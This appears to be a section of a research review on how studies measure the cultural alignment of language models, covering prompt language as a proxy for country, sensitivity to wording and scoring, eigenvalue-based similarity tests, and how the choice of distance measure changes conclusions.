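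### Prompt language as a stand-in for culture

Some researchers ask a language model questions in a language such as Spanish and treat the answers as showing how the model represents speakers of that language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this approach on gpt-4o-mini with 13 survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence are justifiable. For each country, they asked every question ten times in each language used in the survey interviews there, then weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews.

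The answers varied between languages, but languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. The answers matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD countries were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the survey, while countries within each group were mostly slightly further apart.

The results also depended on the topic:

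| Topic | How the model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Breaking civic rules, such as tax evasion | Almost universal condemnation, with little difference between countries |
| Personal morality, such as abortion and divorce | Less variation, with answers close to those in WEIRD countries |
| Suicide, prostitution and the death penalty | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries; mixed elsewhere |
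| Political violence | More variation between countries and generally more acceptance |

Vicario and colleagues describe the model as more restrictive on personal morality than people outside WEIRD countries. This seems to be a mistake, because people in WEIRD countries are more permissive on these matters, so answers close to theirs should be too.

Using language to identify countries causes some of the lost differences. Interviewers used only Portuguese in both Portugal and Brazil, so the model's distance between the two is necessarily 0. Twelve countries and territories used only Spanish, which creates another 66 pairs with a distance of 0. In Kenya, 86% of interviews were in English, so the model's "Kenyan" answer is mostly its English answer, which it also gives for Great Britain. Part of the apparent convergence between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world therefore comes from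 this method. Leaving out pairs that share a language would show how large that part is.

Other studies also found that a model's skill in a language does not reliably predict how well it matches the speakers' values or knows facts about their countries. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared three families of models with the WVS in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In the Gemma models, better language skills went with a closer match to people's values across all four languages, but this was not consistently true of the OpenAI and OLMo models. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often knew more facts about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi.

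*MAKIEval* (2025) measured how much the cultural items a model mentions, such as foods, overlap between prompt languages. For food, ChatGPT's answers overlapped most between European languages and between Japanese and Korean. Most linguists consider Japanese and Korean unrelated, so geography would predict their overlap but a language tree would not. The best design varies the language and the named country separately, so that the researcher can tell which one changed the answer.

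### How much depends on prompts and scoring

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the default test of Tao and colleagues with twelve models. All ten that answered every question, including models from China, were on the self-expression side of the map. The repeat therefore reproduced the general Western default but not the exact positions. GPT-4o was 0.45 from the reference position that Nguyen and Ahmad took from the earlier study, more than twice its original distance from Finland. The method is therefore not precise enough to identify Finland as GPT-4o's closest country.

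A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. By comparison, naming the country had brought GPT-4o an average of 0.85 map units closer to the survey. Rewording could also change individual answers. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of 29 other wordings.

A refusal can also leave a model with no position on the map, as happened when AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the results less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad had earlier reworded the question about God for this purpose, which raised its typical ratio of noise to signal from 0.95 to 1.45.

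They add the variation from random seeds to the variation from wordings, then compare the total with the spread between models. If each source of noise is 0.6 times the spread, the ratio is 1.2, which is above their limit of 1. If the two sources are independent, the usual formula gives √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85, which would pass. The finding that 49 of 117 combinations failed is therefore partly a result of this strict rule.

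### Tests without a single distance

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (ICML 2026) examines the overall pattern of similarities among 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion and currency, without choosing a benchmark distance. According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), the researchers ask a model the same question about every country, record the probability of each possible answer and calculate how similar the model's answers are for different countries.

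They then summarise the table of similarities with two numbers. Effective rank measures how many distinct patterns it contains, and the spectral gap ratio measures how far one pattern dominates. Both come from the table's eigenvalues, which give the strength of each pattern. A simplified case with four countries, where a similarity is either 1 or 0, shows the idea:

| Pattern | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap between the two largest |
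|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike, roughly as for house numbers | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Two matching pairs, roughly as for religion | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four different, as for currency | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |

Countries share staples and also have their own local dishes, so food should have many patterns but a lot of overlap. All eight models treated food like currency, as if each country had a unique cuisine.

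For the human benchmark, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to differ between countries, so the test compares models with people's expectations rather than with what people eat. The method does have some practical support. In 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes, the Llama models, which had scored well on the test, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. There were only six models, however, so other differences between them could explain the result.

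A more basic limit is that eigenvalues don't depend on which countries are similar. A model that paired Norway with Laos and Sweden with Thailand would get the same two numbers as one that paired Norway with Sweden and Laos with Thailand. The test can show that a model has too little or too much structure, but checking whether the model treats the right countries as similar requires comparing country pairs.

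In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) looked at agreement within countries, which distances between national averages leave out. They analysed WVS data from 10 countries on 12 topics using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that infers a group's shared answers from how much its members agree. Models often failed to form a consensus or produced one that was much too strong. For example, if 60% of a country's people accept divorce, a model that makes every simulated person accept it matches the majority but leaves out the disagreement. They also warn that a high score means closeness to the majority, not better cultural knowledge.

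### Where the choice of distance changes the verdict

Distance from the United States can make a failed adaptation look successful. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far models were from six countries before and after a prompt told them to answer as someone from a particular culture. The figures for GPT-5 with an Iranian prompt are:

| GPT-5's distance from | No culture in the prompt | Iranian prompt |
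|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 272 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 |
| China | 237 | 84 |

With an Iranian prompt, GPT-5's distance from Iran did not fall, and the model ended up much closer to China. Its distance from the United States tripled, which would count as strong adaptation if that were the only distance measured. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with a Japanese prompt, which reduced its distance from Japan from 252 to 98. Only the distance from the country in the prompt can distinguish these two results.

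The choice between kilometres and survey distance also affects who seems to be worst served. Daryani and colleagues found that the models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09, and Thailand least accurately, with 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. All four are further from Washington than Iran is, so a researcher who looked only at these five places and used kilometres could conclude that accuracy falls with distance.

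By CFST, however, South Korea is closer to the United States (0.092) than the average country is (0.113), while Muslim-majority countries such as Iran average 0.154. Five countries are too few to settle the question, but they show why a decline with distance in a model's default answers may not appear when the prompt names the country.

A single distance can also hide differences between topics. *CultureScore* (2026) compared Cultural Atlas texts about ten countries on greetings, etiquette, family, religion and important dates. The similarity between the same two countries varied greatly by topic. If a researcher uses one overall distance for every topic, a model that correctly describes two countries as having similar greetings but different family customs could pass on one topic and fail on the other.
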